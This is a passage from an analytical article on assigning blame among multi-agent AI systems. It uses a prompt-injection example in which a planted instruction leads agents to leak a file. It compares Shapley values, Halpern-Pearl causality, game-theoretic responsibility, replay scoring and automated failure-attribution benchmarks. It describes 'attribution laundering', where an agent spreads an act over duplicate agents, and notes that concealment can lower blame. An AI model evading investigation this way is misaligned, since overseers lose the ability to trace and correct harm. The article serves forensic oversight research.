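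Causes that aren't agents raise the same problem. If the investigator also adds the manager who let the executors send confidential files outside, the manager, the outsider, R and P get 7/30 each. Sharma's simulation shows how much leaving out players can distort the result. In one case, a payment program never received confirmation that a customer had paid, and the merchant lost $28. When the players were the faults in message delivery, two of them split the loss at $14 each. A method that considered only the program's own decisions attributed all $28 to the program's failure to ship the goods at the outset, when it had no sign of the payment. That method could not name a fault as a cause, so across all the cases in which Sharma had planted message faults, it attributed to the programs $114,383 of losses that the faults had caused. The amount depends on Sharma's simulation, which used simple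 programs and no language models.

The investigator also has to decide what an agent does when it is "absent" from a group. So far, an absent agent has done nothing. Shah's method instead has the agent choose again in its usual way. If R always forwards planted instructions, it would forward this one even when absent, so its share is 0, much as under COMA. The investigator could instead assume that a better agent would have taken the absent one's place. If each of the four agents could have stopped the transfer by raising an alarm, and a better agent would have done so, the leak required all four to fail and each bears 1/4 of the blame.

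| Players and assumption about absence | Outsider | R | P | Each executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents; an absent agent does nothing | not a player | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Four agents; R, when absent, forwards the instruction as usual | not a player | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Four agents; an absent agent would have stopped the leak | not a player | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Outsider added; an absent player does nothing | 3/10 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/20 |
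| Outsider added; the company's four agents form a union | 1/2 | 5/24 | 5/24 | 1/24 |

The first four rows use Shapley's formula and satisfy its axioms, and the last uses Owen's version. The facts of the leak are the same in every row.

An agent's absence is even harder to specify in a team of language models. Jiang and colleagues point out that the same agents can produce different results depending on the order in which they act and who passes messages to whom. If R is absent, the investigator has to decide whether P receives an empty message, the original document or nothing. If P can read the original document, R may have been unnecessary.

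### Falling short of the best possible result

Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a different total, the team's shortfall from its best possible result. If J is the team's expected reward, the shortfall is:

Δ = J(best joint policy) − J(actual joint policy)

For any group S, Δ(S) is the improvement its members could have made by changing their policies together while everyone else carried on as before. If all four agents in the leaked-file case always act, Δ is 1. R could have made up the whole gap alone, and so could P, but the executors could have done so only together. Triantafyllou and colleagues compare five ways to turn such figures into blame. Applied to the leak, they give:

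| Method | How it sets blame | R and P | Each executor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | What the agent could have improved alone | 1 each | 0 | 2 |
| Max-efficient rationality | As much blame as possible, but no group gets more than it could have prevented | any split of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | Average contribution over all orders | 5/12 each | 1/12 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | Average contribution over all groups, with equal weights | 3/8 each | 1/8 | 1 |
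| Average participation | Splits each group's possible improvement equally among its members who matter, then averages over groups | 1/4 each | 11/60 | 13/15 |

The Shapley shares match the earlier ones because the formula gives the same result whether the investigator adds harmful agents to an empty team or corrects them one by one in a full team. Marginal contribution assigns blame totaling twice the loss. Max-efficient rationality doesn't determine whether R or P should bear the loss. The Banzhaf shares add up to 1 here, but they can exceed the total in other cases. The Shapley value assigns E1 1/12 of the blame even though E1 could not have prevented any of the loss alone, which breaks the rule that no group should get more blame than the loss it could have prevented.

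Triantafyllou and colleagues want an agent's blame never to rise when it changes its policy in a way that improves the team's result. They prove that no method can guarantee this and also satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom. In their proof, two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns 0 if both choose 0, 0.9 if anyone chooses 1, and 2 otherwise. Suppose both choose 0. The team is 2 short of its best result, either agent could have closed the gap by choosing 2, and symmetry gives each a blame of 1. If the first agent chooses 1 instead, the team earns 0.9 and is only 1.1 short, but the second agent can no longer change the result. The second agent's blame must therefore be 0, so the first agent's blame rises to 1.1 even though it improved the result. By the same logic, an agent that partly contained an attack could get more blame than if it had done nothing.

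A simulation produced the same kind of perverse incentive. One agent steered a vehicle across a grid with hazards, and another could override it for a penalty, using a model of how its partner would behave. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, the overriding agent could have reduced its blame by planning with an inaccurate model. Marginal contribution avoided this, as did average participation, the method that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose. To do so, average participation leaves some of the loss unassigned, and in a separate test with four agents, it left more unassigned as more agents had to change together.

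All of these calculations assume that the investigator knows the agents' policies. When Triantafyllou and colleagues replaced the true policies with estimates, the Shapley calculation typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They then tried using the plausible policies most favourable to the team as a whole, which kept the total blame within bounds but could still give an individual agent too much. To satisfy the Blackstone rule, they calculated the lowest blame for each agent that was consistent with the evidence. This never gave an agent too much blame, but it assigned less as the evidence got worse. For four agents, it took about 92 seconds on a laptop, compared with 2 seconds for the ordinary calculation.

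They acknowledge that this caution gives agents that escape blame less reason to improve. In security, it would also reward concealment, because an attacker whose agent left few traces would increase the uncertainty about that agent's policy and so reduce its blame.

The method proposed by Triantafyllou and colleagues judges conduct only by its results. They give the example of two drivers who collide at a junction. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash. The other kept to the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by breaking it. Such a method blames the law-abiding driver more. Likewise, R and P would get equal shares of blame even if R had broken a clear rule against passing on instructions from documents and P had broken none. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best and that theirs should complement an assessment based on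 rules.

### Chance and ability

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to systems in which actions have uncertain results. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow. Car 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop if it brakes, and car 2 has a 0.6 chance if it does. Neither brakes, and they crash.

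The value of a group is the probability of a crash if its members do what they did and everyone else does whatever makes a crash least likely. It is 1 for both cars, 0.6 for car 1 alone, 0.2 for car 2 alone and 0.12 for the empty group, in which both cars brake. The shares are then:

Car 1: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Car 2: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 bears more of the blame because it had the better chance of stopping. The shares add up to 0.88 because there was a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is blamed for that part. This removes one objection to efficiency, that it makes players share the blame for bad luck.

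Linking blame to ability could discourage safety features, even though it seems fair between two cars. The third row of the table of shares follows Mu and Najib's assumption about absent agents. Each executor bears 1/4 if the executors could have raised an alarm that stopped the leak, but 1/12 if the company never gave its agents such an alarm, in which case R and P bear more. A supplier of executors would therefore look better if it left the alarm out, unless the investigator also made the supplier a player.

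Mu and Najib's method requires a complete model of the system, with every state, every action available to each agent, and the probability of each result. It also needs the agents' strategies, a precise definition of the harmful outcome, and a time limit for that outcome to occur. The strategies may depend only on the current state, not on what happened earlier. A language model's next step depends on everything in its context, so each possible context would have to count as a separate state, which would make the model of the system unmanageably large.

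A computer can provably check statements about responsibility using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, which is no worse than for an established logic that omits responsibility. But the result limits memory rather than time, and the algorithm still goes through every group of agents.

An agent's share of responsibility also depends on how the outcome is described. Mu and Najib show that responsibility for "either of two outcomes" generally isn't the sum of the responsibilities for each. They also state that an agent's responsibility can't fall when a broader outcome replaces a narrower one, provided the agents could have avoided the broader one. The leaked file is a counterexample to this second claim. If the outcome is "both copies leak", all four agents are necessary and E1 bears 1/4, but if it is "at least one copy leaks", E1 bears only 1/12. Their proof assumes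 that raising every group's value can't lower anyone's Shapley value, but the Shapley value depends on the differences between groups' values, which can shrink even as the values rise. An investigator who broadens the charge may therefore reduce an agent's share of responsibility.

### Is an explicit division better than none?

Defenders of these methods can accept most of these criticisms. Mu and Najib regard their account of responsibility as interpretable, though they don't claim it is definitive. To calculate that R bears 5/12 of the loss, an investigator has to specify the players, what it means for a player to be absent, and what counts as harm. If R belongs to a supplier, the supplier can challenge any of those choices and redo the calculation. An investigator who reads the logs and declares R "mainly responsible" has made similar choices without writing them down.

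This is a good argument for publishing the calculation, but a weaker one for relying on the answer. A fraction like 5/12 looks like a measurement, and people are likely to quote it without its assumptions. The parties to a dispute also have a stake in the investigator's choice of assumptions. R's supplier would favour the row of the table in which R bears no blame, and the company might favour the one in which R bears 5/12. The axioms can't determine which row to use, because both rows satisfy them.

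Companies that connect their agents could agree, before anything goes wrong, on who the players are, what it means for a player to be absent and how to measure harm. The formula's division of blame would then be easier to justify, but an attacker would never sign such an agreement, so the formula could only divide the loss among the parties that did. Without an agreement, an investigator would do better to report which comparisons hold under every reasonable set of assumptions. In the table of shares, P never bears less than an executor. R usually bears more than an executor but sometimes bears nothing, so any claim that R was more to blame than the executors depends on what the investigator thinks R should have done.

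## Who is a cause when several agents would each have done the harm?

The Shapley value assigned each executor a twelfth of the loss, but it does not show whether either one caused the leak. The usual way to decide, including in courts, is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. R and P pass because the leak required both of them. Neither executor passes, because the other would still have sent the file. This is over-determination, in which several agents each do enough to bring about the harm, so removing any one of them would not prevent it.

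The test can also give the wrong result when one agent is a backup for another. Suppose P had told E2 to send the file only if E1 failed to, and E1 succeeded. E2 would have sent the file if E1 hadn't, so E1 fails the test even though it was the only agent that sent the file. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

Attackers could create either situation on purpose. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for investigating harm by groups of agents. It predicts that an agent that anticipates an investigation will spread its act over interchangeable agents until none of them is a but-for cause, which it calls "attribution laundering".

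### Modelling what depends on what

The best-known repair to the but-for test starts from a structural causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for each. For the leaked file, a variable is 1 if the agent acted and 0 if it didn't:

R = D

P = R

E1 = P

E2 = P

L = 1 if E1 = 1 or E2 = 1, and 0 otherwise

D is 1 if the outsider planted the instruction, and L is 1 if the file leaked. D is set outside the model, and the equations determine the other variables. To find out what would have happened if R had ignored the instruction, the investigator replaces R's equation with R = 0 and solves the rest in order. P, E1, E2 and L all become 0. The later agents respond to the change here, whereas difference rewards leave the rest of the history as it was. The method doesn't allow loops, so if two agents write back and forth, each message needs its own variable.

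The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define a cause in 2001 and revised the definition in 2005. Halpern then simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). In all three versions, the supposed cause and the harm must both have happened, and the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Without that second requirement, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause. There must also be some set of circumstances in which changing the cause would have prevented the harm. The versions differ over which circumstances an investigator may consider.

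The two earlier versions let the investigator give other variables values they never had. If E2 had not sent the file, the leak would have depended on E1, so E1 is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is E2. Without limits on this freedom, almost anything could count as a cause. Halpern gives the example of a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. In the example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition still counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death. Likewise, if one agent prepared a file for a second agent that never sent it, and a third agent leaked the file, the first agent would count as a cause of the leak. The 2005 revision fixed this, but other researchers soon found further counterexamples.

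Halpern's 2015 version takes away most of the freedom. While changing the supposed cause, the investigator may hold other variables at the values they actually had, but may not set them to anything else. X = x is then a cause of the harm φ if both occurred, no smaller part of X would do, and, for some alternative value x′ and some set of variables W with actual values w:

[X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

In words, if X had been x′ while W stayed at w, the harm would not have happened. Every but-for cause still counts as a cause, because W can be empty.

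### One executor or both?

The 2015 definition solves the problem of the idle backup. If E2 is on standby, its equation becomes "E2 = 1 if P = 1 and E1 = 0". E2 in fact did nothing, so the investigator may hold it at 0. With E2 at 0, changing E1 to 0 prevents the leak, so E1 is a cause on its own and E2 is not a cause.

When both executors sent the file, the investigator can only hold E2 at 1, and then changing E1 makes no difference, so neither executor is a cause on its own. Changing both prevents the leak, so the pair is a cause and each executor is what Halpern calls part of a cause. His example is a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have started on its own. An investigator who wants to name individuals can count every member of a joint cause as a cause, as *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) does, following a suggestion of Halpern's. Halpern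 proves that this never adds a cause that the earlier definitions would have left out. But it loses the 2015 definition's distinction between agents that were each necessary, like R and P, and agents that were each sufficient, like the executors.

Sometimes the two situations look alike until the investigator adds detail. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model includes only who threw, Suzy and Billy are in the same position as the arsonist and the lightning. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, the investigator can hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0, and Suzy's throw becomes the only cause. Similarly, suppose both executors sent the file but the company's mail gateway blocked the second copy as a duplicate. The investigator can identify E1 as the cause with delivery records, but can name only the pair without them.

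Even with perfect records, the choice of variables can change the answer. Halpern shows this with the forest fire, and the same method works on the leak. We can add a variable B that is 1 if E2 sent the file and E1 didn't, and 0 otherwise, and have the file leak if E1 = 1 or B = 1. The file then leaks in exactly the same cases as before. But both executors sent the file, so B was 0, and holding B at 0 while changing E1 to 0 prevents the leak. In this model, E1 is a cause on its own and E2 isn't part of any cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that somebody who builds such a model cares only whether the first agent was responsible. That is reasonable in a theory of causes but awkward in a dispute, since E2's supplier could propose this model and E1's supplier could propose the same model with the executors swapped.

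Causes are also hard to assign when agents contribute unequally. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If 50 are enough, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, A is a cause and B is not, though Halpern notes that the law would typically call B a contributing cause. The same difficulty could arise when agents together overload a server with requests, since which of them count as causes would depend on the server's capacity, which none of them knew.

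Finding causes can also take a lot of computation. Halpern proves that checking whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. A computer can quickly verify a proposed answer, here a choice of W and x′, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. If the supposed cause has several members, the problem is D₁ᵖ-complete, because one must also show that no smaller set of them would suffice. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under the 2001 definition and D₂ᵖ-complete under the 2005 definition. Both are harder classes, in which even checking a proposed answer can require solving another hard problem. These results describe the worst case, and an investigator could do the work by hand for four agents.

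### Degrees of responsibility

A definition of cause gives a yes or a no, so it can't express the difference between P, which could have stopped the leak alone, and E1, which could not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the 2001 definition into a score:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the harm depended on this variable. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who chose the winner scores 1.

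In the leaked-file case, R and P each score 1. E1 would matter only if one other variable, E2, changed, so E1 scores 1/2, and so does E2. The scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of the loss. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that they don't behave like probabilities either.

One advantage of scores that need not add up to a fixed total is that adding executors doesn't shift blame onto R and P, as it did under the Shapley value. R and P score 1 however many executors there are, though each executor's own score still falls, to 1/10 if there are ten. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults, because a system in which no component scores highly can survive the loss of several. Each of the ten executors scores low because the attack could lose any nine of them and still succeed, so a low score may reflect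 an attacker's careful planning.

An agent can even lower the score of each of its actions by acting more often. Suppose E1 sends the file three times, E2 sends it once, and the investigator treats each sending as a separate variable. Three other sendings would have to change before any one mattered, so each scores 1/4, half of what it would score if E1 had sent the file only once. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes methods that prevent an agent from lowering its degree of responsibility by increasing the number of its own actions that would have to change. The paper also tested the 2015 definition on Goofspiel, a card game used in multi-agent learning research. The definition often violated two properties that the paper argues a cause should have when agents act in sequence. Correcting for this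 changed the players' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on the method. Investigators who agree on what happened in a long episode could therefore give quite different scores, depending on the definition they use.

A score of 1 also doesn't show whether an agent started the trouble or passed it on. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of agents, labels a party a "conduit" if its messages merely relayed what it had received. R would probably qualify, but P might not, because P turned the text into a job. *AUDITA* also gives omissions their own variables, but only where someone had a duty to act, such as a duty to send a command to halt. Without that restriction, every bystander that could have raised an alarm would count as a cause.

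Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given the probabilities it assigned to different situations before it acted. In their example, one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If E1 assigned an even chance to E2 having received the same job, and was certain that the address was the outsider's, its degree of blame would be ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 3/4. If E1 instead assigned only a 1% chance to the address being the outsider's, its degree of blame would be 0.0075.

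It isn't obvious what probabilities a language model assigns to such things, or whether it assigns any. Chockler and Halpern's example of a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects suggests a way to avoid this problem. The doctor didn't know of the danger, but a lawyer might argue that any doctor should have, and calculate the blame on that basis. An investigator could similarly ask what a well-designed executor should have allowed for. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) observes that neither of Chockler and Halpern's measures considers intention or the other actions open to the agent.

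### What the agents could have done, given what they knew

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) replaces the equations with a game tree, which sets out who moves when, what each player can do, and which situations a player can't tell apart. It then distinguishes two kinds of responsibility for past harm. A group is causally responsible if it could have avoided the harm by playing differently while everyone else kept to the same strategies. It is strategically responsible if, at some point during play, it had a strategy that was sure to avoid the harm given what its members knew. In both cases, the group counts only if no smaller group within it meets the same condition.

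Causal and strategic responsibility differ in a game where two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice, and harm occurs if the choices differ. If one picks heads and the other tails, each is causally responsible, since either could have prevented the harm by choosing the other side. Neither is strategically responsible alone, because neither could have known which side was safe. If a player had instead seen the result of a coin toss and then picked the opposite side, that player alone would have been strategically responsible.

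R couldn't tell the planted instruction from a genuine one, but this doesn't excuse it if the leak is the only harm that counts, because R could have prevented the leak by ignoring every instruction in every document. R and P are each strategically responsible, and so are the executors as a pair. But suppose some documents contain genuine requests to send files, and the company also counts it as a harm if R ignores one. R is then in the position of a player choosing heads or tails, because forwarding is wrong if the instruction is planted, ignoring it is wrong if the instruction is genuine, and R can't tell which it is. In that case, R is causally but not strategically responsible for the leak. Whether deception excuses an agent therefore depends on whether its principal needed it to act on such requests.

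Baier and colleagues also reject Halpern's treatment of Suzy and Billy. To clear Billy, Halpern considers a world in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and Billy's rock still misses. They object that the rock's path isn't a choice that any agent made. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, neither knowing about the other, they would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. For the executors, the approaches compare as follows:

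| Approach | Both sent the file | E2 stood by while E1 sent it | Both sent it, but only E1's copy got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither | neither | neither |
| Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition | each executor | E1 | E1 |
| Halpern's 2015 definition | the pair | E1 | E1 |
| Causal responsibility (Baier and colleagues) | the pair | the pair | the pair |

The last row may be the most useful for preventing another leak, because an executor that was ready to send the file is dangerous whether or not its copy got out. It seems a poor basis for an accusation in the standby case, since E2 only followed a rule that it never had to apply. The two approaches can be combined. *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lesperance, 2026) builds an account of actual causes into a game in which agents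 move at the same time, and shows that causal, strategic and combined responsibility don't always fall on the same agents.

In Baier and colleagues' account, checking whether a group is responsible takes polynomial time, and checking whether an individual is responsible is in NP. They count this as an advantage over Halpern's definition. But the time depends on the size of the game tree, which for language models would be as unmanageably large as the model that Mu and Najib's method requires. Baier and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide responsibility within a group, so the choice of players matters here too.

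### Scoring causes by replay

Nobody has a list of equations for a team of language models, so Sardianos and colleagues propose instead to replay a recorded episode with something changed. Their two basic scores are both differences in the probability of the harm.

The first is the effect of suppressing an agent. The system runs again without the agent, and all the others are free to react:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm if X is suppressed)

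This is the but-for test expressed as a probability. It is 1 for R and P, and 0 for an executor if the other executor also sent the file or would have sent it instead.

The second score makes the same comparison while holding some other events at their recorded values, as Halpern's 2015 definition allows. If E2 was on standby, the investigator can hold it idle, and the effect of suppressing E1 rises from 0 to 1. An agent counts as a cause if the lower end of the 95% interval for its effect across replays exceeds a threshold that the investigator declares with the finding. The investigator also reports how many agents had to be held idle for the effect to appear, which is one here. If the search finds nothing, the investigator reports "no cause found" for the number of held agents tried, which doesn't exonerate anyone.

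When both executors sent the file, holding events at their recorded values doesn't help, because each executor's score stays at 0 whatever else the investigator holds fixed. This method can therefore find the cause when an attack keeps spare agents in reserve, but not when all the agents act at once, unless the investigator also tests groups of agents.

Sardianos and colleagues don't use the 1/(k + 1) score, arguing that k counts variables set to values they never had, which the 2015 definition doesn't allow. *AUDITA* keeps the score by relating the size of a cause under the 2015 definition to the number of changes under the original one. If the smallest cause that includes E1 has two members, one other agent has to change along with it, so k = 1. Two commands that were each sufficient for the harm then score 1/2 each. The disagreement is mostly about how to count changes, but *AUDITA* gives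 a positive score to executors that *HANSARD*'s search for single causes would miss.

To detect redundancy, Sardianos and colleagues add a measure for the team as a whole, the synergy residual. It compares the effect of suppressing all the agents together with the sum of the effects of suppressing them one at a time:

ρ = [v(all agents) − Σ v(each agent)] / v(all agents)

If the team consisted only of E1 and E2, suppressing both would prevent the leak but suppressing only one would not, so ρ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. A value near 1 means no member was decisive alone and the harm came from the combination. An attacker who spreads an act over more duplicates therefore raises the residual. A value of zero or less suggests a chain in which members could each have stopped the harm.

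The four agents in the leaked-file case form a chain that ends in a pair of duplicates. Suppressing R or P has an effect of 1, and suppressing either executor has an effect of 0, so ρ = (1 − 2)/1 = −1. Two necessary agents with no duplicates would also score −1, as would R and P with a hundred executors. Each necessary agent lowers the residual by 1, so two are enough to hide any number of redundant ones. An attacker wouldn't need to plan this, since most attacks on agents probably have to pass through a single point, such as the agent that reads the document. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in such mixed structures.

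An investigator can recover the executors by calculating the residual for part of the team. The residual for E1 and E2 alone, with R and P left as they were, is 1. The investigator can also examine each agent's contribution to the total. Sardianos and colleagues show that the residual multiplied by v(all agents) equals the sum, over all agents, of each agent's Shapley value minus its effect when suppressed alone. That difference is −7/12 for R and for P, and +1/12 for each executor. An investigator can use the positive differences to find duplicates that are not visible in the total. Both methods need many more replays when there are many agents.

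Sardianos and colleagues also propose a warning that would flag an action before any harm occurs, when interchangeable agents lead to it and no single upstream agent is indispensable. R and P are indispensable, so the leak wouldn't trigger the warning. But a company that runs spare copies of its agents for reliability might trigger it constantly.

The proposal is an untested design. It predicts that the replays, rather than the search for causes, will take most of the computation, and each set of held agents needs its own batch of replays. With 700 agents, trying every set of up to two held agents for a single suspect would take 244,651 batches. The largest gap it identifies is how to tell when a replay is a valid guide to what would have happened. If a company rents a model and the supplier has changed it since the incident, the replays would describe a different agent, and the proposal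 advises against making any causal claim.

### Do the scores match people's judgments?

These scores would be more likely to persuade a court if they matched people's judgments after hearing the facts. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, argues that the degree of responsibility matches how people allocate responsibility well, at least qualitatively. In *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (2026), Saxena and colleagues compared human judgments with formal models of causal attribution. Sardianos and colleagues report that no formal measure in this study consistently matched the participants' judgments.

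These findings may be compatible, because a score can rank simple cases correctly and still be wrong when agents act in sequence. People also respond to factors that the formulas leave out. In some psychology experiments, participants held a person more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace, which fits the lower scores for the executors. In a simulated driving task that people shared with an AI system, participants' judgments also depended on how unexpected an agent's action was and how much it actually contributed. If judged by actual contribution, the executors might well be held more responsible than R, since they sent the file.

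Because of this mismatch, Sardianos and colleagues have their system report the evidence and the scores without a verdict. A company that only wants to know which agent to repair can ignore people's intuitions, because R's score of 1 correctly predicts that fixing R would have stopped the leak. A tribunal can't check in the same way whether E1 deserves half of R's score.

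## How well do automated methods find the responsible agent in a trace?

To calculate a score for R or E1, someone first has to work out from the trace what each agent did and which later steps depended on it. A person can do this for four agents and one file. Developers whose agents fail many times a day need a faster method, and since 2025 researchers have tried to automate the work. They have mostly studied accidental failures, such as a team of agents answering a question wrongly, rather than attacks.

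*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most of this work uses. It contains traces of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required web searches, calculations or reading files. An algorithm designed 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, and their traces have at most ten steps. The other 58 traces come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and the longest has 130 steps. Each trace has a label that gives the responsible agent and the step at which that agent went wrong.

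### The decisive error

The labels rest on the idea of a decisive error. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose an agent made a mistake at step t of a failed run. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust what comes after. The mistake is decisive if:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

This applies the but-for test to one step of a trace. If a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

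In the leaked-file case, R's message and P's job are both decisive, because correcting either would have prevented the leak. R gets the blame because it acted first. Choosing the earliest error gives every failure exactly one right answer, which is convenient for a benchmark, but the definition doesn't make an earlier decisive error worse than a later one. When an attacker uses planted text, the rule will tend to pick the first agent that the text deceived. The planted document can't be the answer, because it isn't an agent's action.

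The definition is also imprecise about what happens after a step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If E1 sent its copy first, correcting E1's step would then mean correcting E2's as well, so E1's step would be decisive. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead let the agents continue on their own from the corrected step. E2 would still send the file, so E1's step would not be decisive. The label is R on both readings, but only because R acted earlier.

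Three experts labeled the Who&When traces by reading them, without rerunning the systems. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, and sometimes had to visit the same websites as an agent to check whether it had missed information or the information wasn't there. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. A method that scores well on Who&When therefore matches the experts' agreed but untested opinion about what would have happened.

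### Asking a language model to read the trace

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a language model, GPT-4o, find the error. In the first, the model reads the whole trace at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first apparent mistake. In the third, it decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then keeps halving that part the same way until one step is left.

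Reading the whole trace at once was the best method for finding the agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%. Reading step by step was best for finding the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Accuracy fell as traces got longer, and all three methods almost never found the exact step in traces with more than 90 steps. On the Magentic-One traces, reading the whole trace at once found the exact step about 4% of the time but came within five steps of it 43% of the time.

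Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent, and all three methods blamed it most often. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success, since a developer with many failures to analyse would learn which agent to improve first. The result is less reassuring for someone investigating a single incident, because a method can raise its score by blaming the agent that is usually at fault.

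Results were much better by late 2026, partly because researchers began having the model work out which steps used information from which others before asking it which agent was responsible. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace back from the wrong final answer through the steps that fed into it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and notes where an error enters and where agents pass it on or correct it. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and the model considers whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

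Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, so their gains came mainly from the method. The method found the exact step in 50.0% of the short traces and 32.8% of the long ones. Without error tracing, accuracy on the long traces fell to 1.7%. Removing the loop search mattered more on the short traces, where accuracy fell to 33.3%.

An example in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to connect the steps. A web-browsing agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered that five films appeared in both, when the right answer was six. The table included the missing film, but the assistant had overlooked it, so the error was at step 16. Deng and colleagues' method links such steps into a graph before choosing among them. With GLM-5.2, it found the right agent in 72.3% of all Who&When traces and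 the right step in 52.7%. The best figures among seven other methods using the same model were 63.6% and 43.5%.

Stronger models also helped. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted recent models to read the traces step by step. Anthropic's Opus 5 did about as well as the more elaborate method that Liao and colleagues had built around GPT-4o:

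| Method | Model | Short traces: agent | Short traces: step | Long traces: agent | Long traces: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Tracing errors (Liao and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Step by step (Zheng and colleagues) | Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

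The table's figures from Zhang and colleagues are for tests in which GPT-4o wasn't given the right answer to the team's question. The percentages for Opus 5 are consistent with a test on only 28 long traces, in which case a single trace would change them by 3.6 points. Even at 82% accuracy, the model would identify the wrong agent in almost one case in five.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations held more information about the failing step than their answers did. A simple classifier trained on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step in 47.6% of short traces, while the best prompting method for the same model found it in 14.3%. They conclude that wrong answers don't always reflect a lack of ability. But only the classifier had learned from labelled Who&When traces, so part of its advantage may come from learning where the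 experts tended to place errors.

Knowing that one step used another's output doesn't show which of them was wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly calculated that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The paper's method checks selected handoffs between steps and classifies each one, for example as a new error, an inherited error or a repair. Using only the links between steps gave mixed results, but adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of traces where the paper measured the effect.

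This distinction would help with the leaked file, but it wouldn't settle who was at fault. R accepted an unverified instruction, which looks like a new error, and P passed it on. Yet the company may have relied on P to check where its jobs came from. *VerifyMAS* (2026), which also uses a language model as the judge, allows several agents to be responsible. Its prompt excludes agents that only followed a faulty agent's instructions, unless their own action also contributed to the failure. E1 and E2 sent the file by following an instruction, so both the rule and the exception seem to apply to them.

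### Planted errors are easier to find

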